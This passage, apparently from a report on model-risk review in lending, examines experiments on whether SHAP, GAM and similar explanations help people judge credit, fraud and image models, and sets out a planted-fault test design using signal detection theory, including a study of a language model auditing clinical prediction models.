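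One question in the experiment showed a person's attribution chart with the model's prediction cropped out and asked what the model had predicted. The correct answer came from adding up the bars. One tempting wrong answer relied on the large negative starting value, and another on the person never having married. A credit reviewer would make a similar mistake if she saw one long bar for missed payments and concluded that the model would refuse the applicant, when several shorter bars outweighed it.

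The times and effort ratings fit this account. People with static charts answered quickly, reported less effort and asked for fewer hints. Some said the charts agreed with common sense, and they seem to have looked no further. People with machine learning experience also satisficed, though those who had spent more hours with such tools were slightly less likely to pick the answer that merely looked obvious on the chart.

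The answers are weaker evidence. Three of the five options on each question were plausible in some way, so random guessing would pick one of them 60% of the time. The groups with tools chose plausible options between 55% and 65% of the time. The SHAP group's answers were spread across the options almost as evenly as random guesses would be. The GAM group did better, choosing the fully accurate option 33% of the time (guessing would give 20%) and the plainly wrong one only 10% of the time. People who clicked carelessly to collect a $25 gift card could have produced much of this pattern without weighing whether an answer was good enough.

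Kaur and colleagues had hoped that interactive tools would make people think harder. Participants using these tools reported more effort but answered no more accurately than those with static charts. One called the What-If Tool's interface "extremely burdensome to navigate". Kaur and colleagues conclude that these participants put their effort into operating the tool and then relied on quick judgements.

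In an exploratory analysis, people with more correct answers were less confident in those answers (a correlation of −0.25) and less willing to see the data and model used in practice (−0.28). The second measure is close to a deployment rating, and one of its questions was whether the dataset would suit a bank's loan-approval tool. These correlations are weak evidence that doubt makes a better reviewer, because each accounts for less than a tenth of the variation and both pool all five groups. The comparison group was the most accurate and also gave more cautious ratings, which would produce a negative correlation even if confidence and accuracy were unrelated within each group.

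In the earlier income survey, people who said they understood the charts did tend to read them more accurately. The two results are compatible, because everyone in that survey got charts and was asked about understanding them, not about confidence in particular answers. Together, the results suggest that a lender can't infer much from a reviewer's confidence without knowing what she had to do to reach it.

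### Whether the charts caused the gap

The comparison group also had access to explanations. Its notebook contained code for a global feature ranking and for partial dependence values, but participants had to plot those values themselves. The notebook also linked to software for explaining single predictions but did not include the code to run it. People in this group wrote their own code and read documentation far more often than people in the other groups. The experiment therefore compares explanations that people had to assemble with ready-made ones.

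This makes the finding less dramatic but more useful to a lender. It suggests that a reviewer may learn more by producing her own charts than by looking through the developer's slides, perhaps because writing the code forces her to handle the data. It doesn't show that she is better off never seeing a SHAP chart. The longer time is also less surprising, because some of the 19.7 minutes went on coding rather than on thinking about the answers. The times varied widely (the standard deviation was 17.3 minutes), so some people must have taken far longer than the average.

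Hints are a less likely cause. The comparison group used about twice as many hints as the groups with static charts, and one of its hints showed the attribution chart that the other groups saw automatically. But the groups with interactive tools used as many as the comparison group and had the lowest scores.

Uneven drop-out could also have created a gap. Kaur and colleagues made the comparison task the hardest and added hints partly to stop people from quitting. If less motivated people quit that group but stayed in the others, the comparison group would look better even if the charts had no effect. They report that 25 people finished in the comparison group and 22 to 25 in each of the others, but not how many started.

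A rough calculation suggests that drop-out may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. Suppose that the tools make no difference, that every group starts with the same mix of people, that careful people average 59%, and that careless people guess and average 40%. The groups with tools averaged 42%, so only about one person in eight would have been careful. For the comparison group to average 59%, nearly all of its careless members, or about seven-eighths of everyone who started, would have had to quit. Fewer would have had to quit if the tempting wrong answers pulled careless people below 40%, as they were designed to do.

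The experiment gives fairly good evidence that quick access to charts did not produce understanding in these volunteers, but much weaker evidence that the charts damaged understanding they would otherwise have had. A study could distinguish these possibilities by adding a group that writes code and also receives finished charts.

### A sound model and a faulty one

Neither the income experiments nor the bank sessions included a sound model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) included one in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds from photographs.

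The faulty version relies on a misleading cue. The researchers create such a model by adding a mark, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, to the training pictures of one class only. To check that the model has learned the mark, they add the mark to pictures the model had placed in other classes. They call the model faulty if more than 85% of its predictions switch to the marked class. A sound model's predictions switch less than 10% of the time.

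Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions:

- SmoothGrad highlights the parts of a picture that most affect the prediction.
- TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept, such as stripes, for which the user supplies example pictures.
- Influence functions list the training pictures that most affected the prediction.

The researchers warned some participants, but not others, about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median recommendation on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

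| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who weren't warned, because a median of 3 is not a rejection. Among people who were warned, only those who used TCAV rejected the faulty model.

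The same ratings can also be read more favorably. Among people who weren't warned, the faulty model got a median rating of 4 from those who saw only predictions and 3 from those who saw any of the explanations. People with influence functions also gave the sound model a 3, so they had simply become more cautious. But people with SmoothGrad or TCAV still gave the sound model a 4. A committee that required a median of 4 would have approved both models based on the predictions-only ratings, but only the sound model based on the SmoothGrad or TCAV groups' ratings. Explanations seem to have helped people tell the two models apart, though not enough for most of them to reject the faulty one.

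Among people with TCAV, the warning lowered the median rating for the faulty model from 3 to 2 and for the sound model from 4 to 3. These participants became stricter, but the gap between the two models stayed at one point, so the medians don't show that they became better at distinguishing a good model from a bad one. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, though, and could hide a small improvement. People with SmoothGrad gave the same median ratings with and without the warning.

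People who were warned about a hidden cue but saw only predictions rated the faulty model above the sound one. That difference may well be chance. The warning was unsurprisingly of little use to them, because they could not check for the cue.

### Why an unsuspected cue is hard to see

Adebayo and colleagues also compared explanations by computer, without participants. In one test, a model that estimated the maturity of children's hand bones from X-rays had learned to rely on a hospital tag. The pixel-highlighting methods picked out the tag when the X-ray had one. To detect the problem from X-rays without a tag, someone would have had to notice a subtler difference between the pixels highlighted for this model and those highlighted for a sound one.

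TCAV has a similar limitation, because it scores only the concepts the user thinks to test. The researchers scored the bones that a radiologist would look at, such as those of the wrist, and found no detectable difference in scores between the sound model and the faulty one. They found the dependence on the tag only when they tested for the tag itself.

The pixel-highlighting methods also often highlighted a tag when the model was sound and did not rely on it. A reviewer who already suspected the tag could take this as confirmation and reject a good model. With the blurred background, the methods were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

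A credit reviewer has one clear advantage over these participants, because a feature ranking lists inputs by name. She can see "account reviews" near the top without having suspected it beforehand. But the list gives her no reason to look at an income of exactly €32,000, or to check whether loan terms fall on multiples of 12 months. The results for people without a warning probably apply better to such faults inside an input. No experiment has yet compared sound and faulty credit models in this way.

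### Credit and fraud cases, one at a time

Far more experiments are about single decisions, which are easier to score because the researcher knows how each case turned out. The study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues is the most relevant to lending because it includes two credit datasets, German Credit and FICO's HELOC files. The others concern maternal health, income and card fraud.

The study's 37 participants completed 3,735 reviews. For each review, they saw the applicant's or customer's details and a risk score from either a logistic regression or boosted trees, then chose "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. Each participant reviewed some cases with no explanation and others with one of eight versions of Shapley values, in random order and without knowing which version they were seeing. This design compares participants with themselves, so a few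 unusually skilled people can't distort the result.

The table gives odds ratios relative to reviews without an explanation. The accuracy ratios compare the odds of a correct decision, and the confidence ratios compare the odds of a higher rating. A ratio of 1 means no change, and 1.5 means the odds are 50% higher.

| How the method fills in absent inputs | Odds ratio for accuracy | Odds ratio for confidence |
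|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| Evenly spread random values | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| Values from other cases (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| Each value from a different case (joint-marginal) | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| Values from similar cases (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 |
| Values that would change the prediction (counterfactual) | 1.02 | 1.55 |
| Values from cases in a chosen score range | 0.79 | 1.30 |

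None of the accuracy ratios differs from 1 by more than chance could explain. Confidence rose most clearly with average, conditional and counterfactual values. With conditional values, a group strongly confident in 40% of its decisions would become strongly confident in about 51%. A lender has a further reason to be wary of conditional values, because they can assign an attribution to an input that the model ignores.

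Oliveira e Silva and colleagues say that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence". This is a little too strong because two of the eight ratios are close to 1. Their claim that no version reliably improved accuracy is better supported, but the study doesn't rule out a moderate effect. For the conditional version, the margin of error runs from about 0.68 to 1.44. If people were right 70% of the time without explanations, the data would be compatible with anything from 61% to 77% with them.

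The researchers describe greater confidence with unchanged accuracy as a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output more than its accuracy justifies. That is plausible, but the argument has two gaps. Their main results don't separate cases in which people followed a wrong score from those in which they overrode a right one. Also, added confidence is a problem only if people were already confident enough. Someone who is right 70% of the time but unsure of every decision should become more confident, and a scale of weak, moderate and strong can't distinguish her from someone who was already overconfident.

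The participants' accuracy depended much more on the model than on the explanation. The further the model's score was from the true outcome, the less often they were right, with an odds ratio of 0.19 per unit of error. Their confidence fell only slightly (0.80), so they had at best a weak sense of when the score was wrong.

Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and on each dataset most participants said they had no knowledge of the subject. The published odds ratios combine all five datasets, so they don't show whether credit differs from the rest, but the authors have released the records of individual reviews, from which others could calculate separate results for the credit cases. Five of the seven authors work at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. The company has little to gain from a finding that explanations don't improve decisions,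 so the affiliation is not a strong reason for doubt.

### Fraud analysts and a result that changed

Feedzai's researchers had also worked on two earlier studies of fraud analysts, which reached different conclusions. In 2021, Jesus and colleagues asked fraud analysts at an online retailer to accept or reject transactions. The analysts were faster but much less accurate when they saw a model's risk score than when they saw only the transaction data. Adding explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy.

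Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the study with the same retailer under more realistic conditions. In the earlier version, half of the transactions were fraudulent. The new version used 15%, the true share among transactions the retailer sends to analysts. Analysts could now pass a suspicious case to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The researchers also counted the money lost to wrong decisions, because approving a large fraud costs a retailer more than delaying a small honest purchase.

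Two new conditions served as placebos. In one, the "explanation" listed randomly chosen inputs, and in the other it listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. Three analysts reviewed 500 transactions in each of the seven conditions.

| What analysts saw | Seconds per case | Revenue lost to errors | Accuracy | Share of fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 79 | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% |
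| Data and score | 51 | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 67 | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 66 | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58 | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Data, score and random inputs | 56 | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| Data, score and irrelevant inputs | 62 | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% |

The score saved the analysts almost half a minute per case and improved their accuracy. Adding explanations used up part of the time saved and did not measurably improve accuracy or revenue. The analysts caught about ten percentage points less fraud with real explanations than with the score alone, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the difference could be due to chance.

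Accuracy is a poor measure here in any case. Approving every transaction would be right 85% of the time, a higher accuracy than in any of the seven conditions. The same problem arises in lending. If 6% of borrowers default, approving everyone is 94% accurate, but the missed defaults matter a great deal to a lender that loses far more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan.

The new mix of transactions doesn't by itself explain the changed result. If we apply the analysts' error rates from the later study to a mix that is half fraud, their accuracy is about 69% with the score alone and 64–65% with real explanations, so the earlier benefit doesn't reappear. The analysts must therefore have behaved differently in the two studies, whether because they expected less fraud, because they could escalate doubtful cases, or by chance. The researchers changed several things at once, so they can't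 say which one mattered.

Confidence rose again with explanations. Analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increase for SHAP was small enough to be due to chance. The analysts went through the conditions in a set order, so growing familiarity with the task could have added to their confidence. However, their confidence fell back in the placebo conditions, which came last. This suggests that the content of the explanations mattered too.

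The analysts also rated the quality of the information much lower when the explanations were nonsense, but their decisions were about as good and they did not escalate more cases. Similarly, the people who saw swapped labels in the income survey lost confidence in the model but were just as willing to deploy it.

Amarasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that three analysts is a very small sample. The study compares transactions rather than people, so the results describe how these three analysts worked with these charts. Jesus and Bizarro worked on both this study and the 2026 one, so the similar findings don't come from fully independent teams.

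### Where explanations did help

Adebayo and colleagues noticed a contradiction in earlier work. Researchers had repeatedly used explanations to expose misleading cues, but people in user studies struggled to do so. In a well-known success, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016 and used it to show that an image model recognised wolves by the snow behind them. In 2020, Han and colleagues used influence functions to trace a language model's predictions to quirks in its training data.

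In most of these successes, the researchers already knew or suspected what the cue was, so they could choose an example that contained it and use the explanation method on the right outcome. If they suspected that a model relied on snow, for example, they could quickly confirm it by seeing the snow highlighted in a picture. The participants in the user studies had no such suspicion and worked with whatever examples they happened to get.

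Most of the successes also lacked a comparison group. They show that an explanation can reveal a fault, but not that people would have missed the fault without it. A study by Lundberg and colleagues, in which anaesthetists used a model with SHAP explanations during surgery, has the same limitation. As Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, the results suggest that the system as a whole could improve decisions. But no group saw the risk score alone, so the study can't show whether the explanations contributed.

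Incentives may matter too. Kaur and colleagues mention an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which people solved mazes with help from an AI system. The researchers varied the pay for good performance and the difficulty of the explanations, and found conditions in which people relied less on wrong advice. Solving a maze is very different from reviewing a credit model, partly because a person can use the maze explanation to check the answer. Many credit explanations don't allow this. For example, a reviewer can't verify that an applicant's risk is 30% from an attribution of 12 points for missed payments.

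Reviewers can miss mistakes in a readable model too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people the coefficients of a linear model of house prices. Participants still found it hard to spot the model's mistakes, and Kaur and colleagues report that too much transparency made people more likely to follow a wrong prediction. A lender that replaces boosted trees with a scorecard removes the risk of an inaccurate explanation, but its reviewers still have to notice the scorecard's mistakes.

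A lender can reproduce the most favourable of these conditions fairly easily by giving reviewers a list of specific problems to look for, such as inputs that staff record after a default or values that someone filled in, and asking them to choose applicants whose files would reveal each one. Adebayo's results are a reason to include a sound model in any trial of such a list, because warned reviewers may reject more models of every kind.

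### From single applicants to the whole model

The disappointing results from single cases don't show that explanations are useless for approving a model, because the two kinds of reviewer start with different information. The fraud analysts already had the details of each transaction, so a list of the model's reasons often repeated what they could see for themselves. A validator can't see how boosted trees use their inputs without some method of explaining them. A chart that doesn't help anyone decide about one applicant may still show her that account reviews rank second in the model.

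Reviewers also have little room to improve when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a model correctly gives an applicant a 23% risk of default. A lender with a 20% cut-off is right to refuse, but 77% of such applicants would have repaid, and a study that scores decisions against outcomes counts each of those refusals as a mistake. A reviewer who answered "no risk" every time would be right in 77% of these cases, and she could not do better without information that the model lacks. The participants in the 2026 study reviewed cases from around the decision threshold, so this limit may partly explain why the study found no benefit from explanations.

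Skill at one task with explanations also does not predict skill at another. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people's ability to predict a model's output with the help of an explanation did not indicate how well explanations would help them make real decisions. This is a reason for caution in drawing conclusions about model approval from either case reviews or the five questions about the income model.

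The effect on confidence carries over somewhat better, because it appeared in both kinds of review. People given ready-made charts of the income model were more confident but less accurate than the comparison group, and explanations raised confidence in the case reviews without improving decisions. In the dog-breed experiment, however, explanations made people less willing to recommend the faulty model. An approval committee therefore can't correct for the effect of explanations by discounting every reviewer's confidence by a fixed amount.

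A committee may approve a credit model with a known weakness because it expects loan officers to catch the doubtful cases. The two case-level studies bear directly on that decision, and neither found that explanations made people better at catching such cases. A committee that relies on its officers this way can have them decide a sample of old applications, with and without explanations, and compare the losses.

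## How to measure whether a reviewer's confidence is warranted

A lender can test its own reviewers by giving them some credit models it knows to be sound and others in which it has planted a fault, then comparing each verdict with the truth. None of the studies described so far did all of this with credit models.

### Preparing the models

Somebody outside the review team, such as an internal auditor, assembles 20 credit models. Ten have passed every direct test the lender can run. In each of the other ten, the auditor plants one fault, such as a column that staff fill in after a default, and retrains the model. The reviewer gets the usual file for each model but isn't told which ones are faulty.

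Before talking to colleagues, the reviewer records her decision on each model, any faults she found, and her estimate of the probability that the model is sound. At the end, she estimates how many of the planted faults she caught, so that her estimate can be compared directly with the actual number.

Naming the fault matters because a reviewer can reject a faulty model for the wrong reason. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, checked for this in five language models that reviewed restaurant recommendations. In 98% of the correct rejections, the language model named the requirement that the restaurant failed. A credit reviewer who rejects a leaky model because its accuracy seems low is right to reject it, but she would probably approve a more accurate model with the same leak.

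The reviewer should never see both the sound and the faulty version of the same model, because comparing them is easier than judging either alone. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment plans from published machine learning papers, planted one flaw in a copy of each, and asked language models which version was sounder. Every language model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse when it had to score the two plans separately.

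The auditor also has to check that each planted fault is a real fault. Ebadian and colleagues asked people with graduate training in machine learning to check a sample of their pairs, and estimated from their answers that 86% of the planted flaws were valid. The share was lower among the hardest pairs. The checkers accepted the flaw as valid in only 52 of 79 pairs that the three strongest language models had all got wrong. In most of the disputed pairs, they agreed that the plan had changed, but thought the change was a reasonable alternative or were unsure that it did any harm. A lender that skips this check will count some sensible approvals as missed faults.

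### Why the test needs sound models and no hints

A reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted fault. Without sound models, the lender can't tell her apart from an excellent reviewer.

The same gap makes it hard to interpret *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026), in which 83 people saw a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. People who received the most explanatory material followed the model in 82.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. Of the 28 people who received the least, 12 noticed a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. The extra material may have made people worse at telling a fair model from an unfair one, or it may have made them more favorable to any model. Because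 everyone judged the same discriminatory model, the experiment could not distinguish these explanations. It would have needed a fair model as well.

Hints distort the result in the other direction. When Ebadian and colleagues told two language models that one of the plans contained a flaw, the models chose the sound plan more often. Naming the kind of flaw brought the largest further improvement. The hard part for a credit reviewer is thinking of a question such as "did staff enter account reviews after the default?", and with a hint she no longer has to think of it herself. The detection counts from the sessions at the bank and the technology company include detections made with this kind of help.

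A reviewer who normally works from a checklist should have it in the test too, provided that the checklist is the same for every model and the auditor did not write it with the planted faults in mind.

### A constructed example

Suppose that a reviewer completes the test with these results, which are invented:

| | Rejected | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 faulty models | 4 | 6 |
| 10 sound models | 1 | 9 |

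The reviewer's hit rate $H$, the share of faulty models she rejects, is 40%. Her false-alarm rate $F$, the share of sound models she rejects, is 10%. If only three of her four correct rejections name the planted fault, she has identified the fault in only 30% of the faulty models.

Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists use for yes-or-no judgements, separates two reasons for such a result. It assumes that every model gives the reviewer some degree of suspicion, that faulty models give more on average, and that she rejects a model when her suspicion passes a threshold. Her sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the average suspicion for faulty and for sound models, in standard deviations. Her criterion, $c$, is where she puts the threshold. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas as

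$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 40% becomes −0.25 and 10% becomes −1.28. The reviewer's $d'$ is therefore −0.25 + 1.28 = 1.03. Someone who rejects at random would have a $d'$ of 0.

Her criterion is +0.77, so she rejects a model only when she is very suspicious of it. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of 0, she would reject about 70% of the faulty models and 30% of the sound ones. Her overall accuracy would rise only from 65% to 70%, but she would let through three faulty models instead of six. A lender that wants fewer misses can therefore ask her to be stricter, although she would then reject more sound models. This is much easier than teaching her to better distinguish faulty models from sound ones.

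If she rejected none of the sound models, $F$ would be 0 and $z(F)$ would be minus infinity, so the formula would give no usable answer. The usual correction adds half a rejection to each row and one model to each total. It lowers her $d'$ from 1.03 to 0.87, which shows how much the estimate depends on one or two models.

The lender can check the reviewer's confidence against her 15 approvals, of which 9, or 60%, were sound. If she gave those models an average probability of 85% of being sound, her confidence was 25 points too high. When it has enough approvals, the lender should make the same comparison within bands of confidence. A reviewer who is right more often when she says 90% than when she says 70% gives the committee useful information even if both figures are too high.

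### When faulty models are rarer

Half the models in the test are faulty, a higher share than one would expect in practice. Suppose that 20% of the models developers submit are faulty, and that the reviewer approves faulty and sound models at the same rates as in the test. Of 100 submissions, she approves 12 of the 20 faulty models and 72 of the 80 sound ones. Her approval therefore lowers the chance that a model is faulty only from 20% to about 14% (12/84).

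The committee learns more from a rejection. She rejects 8 faulty models and 8 sound ones, so a rejected model has a 50% chance of being faulty. The committee therefore has good reason to investigate it, but not yet to scrap it.

Her stated confidence of 85% would be almost exactly right in this more realistic mix, where about 86% of the models she approves are sound. She may have carried that figure over from her normal work, where most models are sound. The 25-point gap shows overconfidence only if she knew that half of the test models were faulty. The lender therefore has to either tell reviewers the mix of models in the test, even though this makes them somewhat more suspicious, or convert their answers to the mix they had in mind.

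Her review also contributes little to her 86%, because an employee who approved everything without opening the files would be right 80% of the time. To find out what the review adds, a committee should look at $d'$, or at the fall in the error rate from 20% to 14%, as well as calibration.

Whether she should be stricter depends on how harmful each kind of error is. With the criterion at 0, she would approve about 6 of the 20 faulty models instead of 12, and reject about 24 of the 80 sound ones instead of 8. Approving six fewer faulty models justifies rejecting sixteen more sound ones if approving a faulty model does more than about three times as much harm as holding up a sound one. For a model that will decide thousands of loans, it probably does.

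### How many models the test needs

Ten faulty models are too few to measure the hit rate precisely. The 95% interval for 4 out of 10 runs from about 17% to 69%, so the reviewer might catch only one fault in six or as many as two in three. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, with an interval from 2% to 40%. Someone who rejected 5 of the 20 models at random would reject at least four faulty ones about 15% of the time.

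The evidence on her confidence is a little firmer, because the interval for 9 sound models out of 15 approvals is 36% to 80%, which excludes 85%.

| Faulty models in the test | Rejected | 95% interval for the hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 17% to 69% |
| 40 | 16 | 26% to 55% |
| 100 | 40 | 31% to 50% |

Estimating the hit rate to within ten percentage points either way takes about 100 faulty models and 100 sound ones. No lender will ask one person to review 200 models, so lenders have to pool the results of several reviewers. They then learn how good their review process is, but much less about each reviewer.

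Pooling works best if the reviewers see different models. When $m$ people judge the same model, their answers tend to agree, and $n$ judgements are worth only about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation between judgements of the same model. If ten reviewers all judge the same ten faulty models and $\rho$ is 0.3, their 100 judgements are worth about 27. If the lender prepares 50 faulty models and gives each to two reviewers, 100 judgements are worth about 77. (Judgements by the same person also resemble one another, which lowers both figures.) Planting another fault mostly takes computing time, while another review takes a specialist's time, so a lender should be generous with models.

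A small test can still identify a reviewer who misses most faults. For example, one who rejects none of ten faulty models probably catches fewer than 28% of such faults.

### Comparing review files

The auditor can use the same test to find out which material helps reviewers. The auditor prepares three versions of each model's file. One contains explanations (rankings, curves, attribution charts and reason codes), one contains the results of the lender's direct tests, and one contains both. All three include the same documentation and accuracy figures. Each reviewer sees every model once and works with all three versions across the set of models. The auditor rotates the versions among reviewers so that no version is paired with easier models than the others.

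The invented results below come from 50 faulty and 50 sound models for each file. The last two columns cover only the models that reviewers approved.

| File | Faulty models rejected | Sound models rejected | $d'$ | Stated confidence | Share actually sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 20 | 5 | 1.03 | 85% | 60% |
| Direct tests | 35 | 5 | 1.81 | 78% | 75% |
| Both | 41 | 9 | 1.83 | 90% | 82% |

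Reviewers do better here with direct tests than with explanations, catching 15 more faulty models with no more false alarms. Adding explanations to the tests leads reviewers to reject six more faulty models but also four more sound ones, and $d'$ barely changes. They have become stricter without getting better at telling the models apart, and the lender could have achieved the same effect by asking them to be stricter. Their confidence also becomes less accurate.

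Benk and Miller found a shift of this kind when they asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a certain theme, with different kinds of AI help or none. Neither accuracy nor $d'$ differed significantly between the groups. But people who received a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present, and those who also received an explanation needed the least. People who had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation kept roughly the same criterion as people without help.

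In the restaurant study, the reviewers shifted towards rejection. Chen and colleagues had language models review an assistant's recommendations, attaching increasingly detailed accounts of how the assistant had supposedly checked them. The models caught almost every error at every level of detail, but they rejected 60% of the correct recommendations with a detailed account and 39% with none. $d'$ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. Two of the five models hardly changed. Using the combined rates for all five, the researchers calculate that the detailed account was worth having only if a missed error was at least fifteen times as bad as a false alarm. One study used word puzzles and the other used language models as reviewers, so we can't tell from either which way credit reviewers would shift.

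The direct-test file has to contain all the tests the lender runs on every model, including those that find nothing. If the auditor adds a timestamp check only where a leak exists, reviewers can infer the leak from the check's presence. Tests can also miss faults, and the lender can measure how often this happens by running them on the models with planted faults before any reviewer sees the results.

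In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) test software that looks for hidden biases in language models that decide loan applications and similar cases. It writes two versions of an application that differ in one respect, such as the applicant's gender, and counts how often the decision changes in each direction. Because it tests many attributes, it uses a stricter threshold of evidence for each, so that chance alone rarely produces a finding. To validate the software, they instructed a language model to be biased. The software found 85% of the 40 biases that the model was told to hide, and correctly left out all 40 that the model stated openly. They don't report a matching trial on a model without any bias, so the validation doesn't provide an ordinary false-alarm rate. The loan applications were also synthetic, and a language model reading an application is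 not a credit model in the usual sense.

An auditor can compare a faulty model's explanations with a sound model's by computer, without reviewers. If the explanations look the same, nobody can use them to tell the models apart. Adebayo and colleagues call their version of this comparison a cause-for-concern measure. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) pursues the same idea with a score that works across all types of explanation. Its subtitle is more optimistic than Adebayo's results that some methods can reveal a cue nobody suspected. The lender can also run a pilot in which reviewers work without explanations, as *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) recommends, to see what they already get right and then choose explanations that add to it.

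### A language model as the auditor

In a blinded test in November 2026, Liu and Yang applied much of this design to medicine, with a language model as the reviewer (*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*). They trained eight clean models on a public stroke trial to predict either death or the combined outcome of death or dependency at six months. They then made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Some copies underestimated risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had an abrupt step in risk at a threshold, such as a certain blood pressure.

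GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each of the 32 models three times. It could send invented patients to each model and read the predicted risk, but it saw no real patients, no outcomes and none of the model's workings. The instructions defined the three kinds of problem to report but did not mention planted flaws. Liu and Yang fixed the scoring rules before the first audit. While checking their set-up, they found that error messages in an early version of the query tool revealed the layer of code that added the flaw, and they removed this clue before starting. A lender's auditor should look for similar clues, such as file dates that show which models were recently retrained.

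The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96%. Its three audits of each model always agreed, so the 72 audits amount to 24 independent cases, which gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. It missed one flaw, the smallest of the reversed effects, in all three audits. A script that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 flaws, but they knew which kinds to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors.

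The list of problems was much less reliable. The language model reported an average of 17.3 problems per audit on the clean models and 10.0 on the flawed ones. Both groups contained the same mix of model types, so the type of model doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the language model left out small irregularities when it found one large flaw. It reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models, so a lender that rejected every model with a reported problem would reject seven out of eight clean ones.

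Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 655 (60%) failed. To pass, most reports had to describe an effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds in the model's average behaviour. When Liu and Yang looked at the failures afterwards, most were not inventions:

| What the failed reports described | Number |
|---|---|
| An effect in the reported direction and at least half the reported size, but below 0.25 | 412 |
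| An effect present for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 |
| Nothing they could find in the model | 164 |

Reports with no basis in the model made up 15% of all those checked. Liu and Yang chose these categories after seeing the results, so the exact split deserves less weight than the 60%. In 68 of the 69 successful audits, the language model listed the planted flaw first. The order is less helpful for models with no planted flaw, where the first problem listed passed the check in only 6 audits.

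The language model listed unexpected relationships in the clean models and gave the probability that each would hold among later patients. Its confidence was also a weak guide, since those probabilities separated the relationships that held from the rest with an AUC of only 0.66.

None of this evidence comes from lending, but a credit model could have the same three kinds of flaw. It could underestimate risk for self-employed borrowers, treat missed payments as a good sign, or predict a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary income. A language model with the same access could probably find equally large flaws of these kinds at little cost. The study gives no reason to expect it to find leakage, a changed borrower population or a wrong overall default level, because those faults concern dates and outcomes that the predictions alone don't contain.

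The small effects might matter more in credit than the 0.25 rule suggests. A step of 0.2 in log-odds can raise a predicted risk from 18% to 21%, past a 20% cut-off. A lender should base its own threshold on how many decisions an effect would change. It should also expect its "sound" models to have real irregularities of this kind, and decide before the test how large one must be to count as a fault. Most usefully, it should have a program check every reported problem against the model before a person investigates it.

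### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones. Liu and Yang's were typically large, at a full unit of log-odds, and the only one the language model missed was small. Planted faults also come one at a time. Ebadian and colleagues regard their accuracy figures as optimistic because real plans can contain several interacting weaknesses, and because some choices are impossible to judge on paper.

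The lender can reduce the difference by using faults from its own past models. For example, if it once withdrew a model because a supplier had changed the meaning of a column, the auditor can recreate that change in another model. But a test that used only past faults would have its own bias, because the lender knows only about the faults that somebody found. The auditor can also plant kinds of faults that nobody has caught yet.

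It also helps to plant the same fault in several sizes. For example, the auditor could build three models in which living in one district adds 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 respectively to the log-odds of default, and report the hit rate for each. A result such as "reviewers catch most effects of 1.0 and almost none of 0.2" is useful even if nobody knows how large natural faults tend to be. A single overall hit rate depends heavily on the mix of sizes the auditor chose.

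### Whether reviewers behave differently in a test

Reviewers who know they are taking a test will probably look harder than usual. They also expect to find something, and research on visual search suggests that this expectation matters. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments in which people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. When researchers make targets rare, the share that people miss can rise from 10% to 30–40%, mainly because people need more evidence before they report a target (a shift in criterion), while $d'$ changes little. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern as novices.

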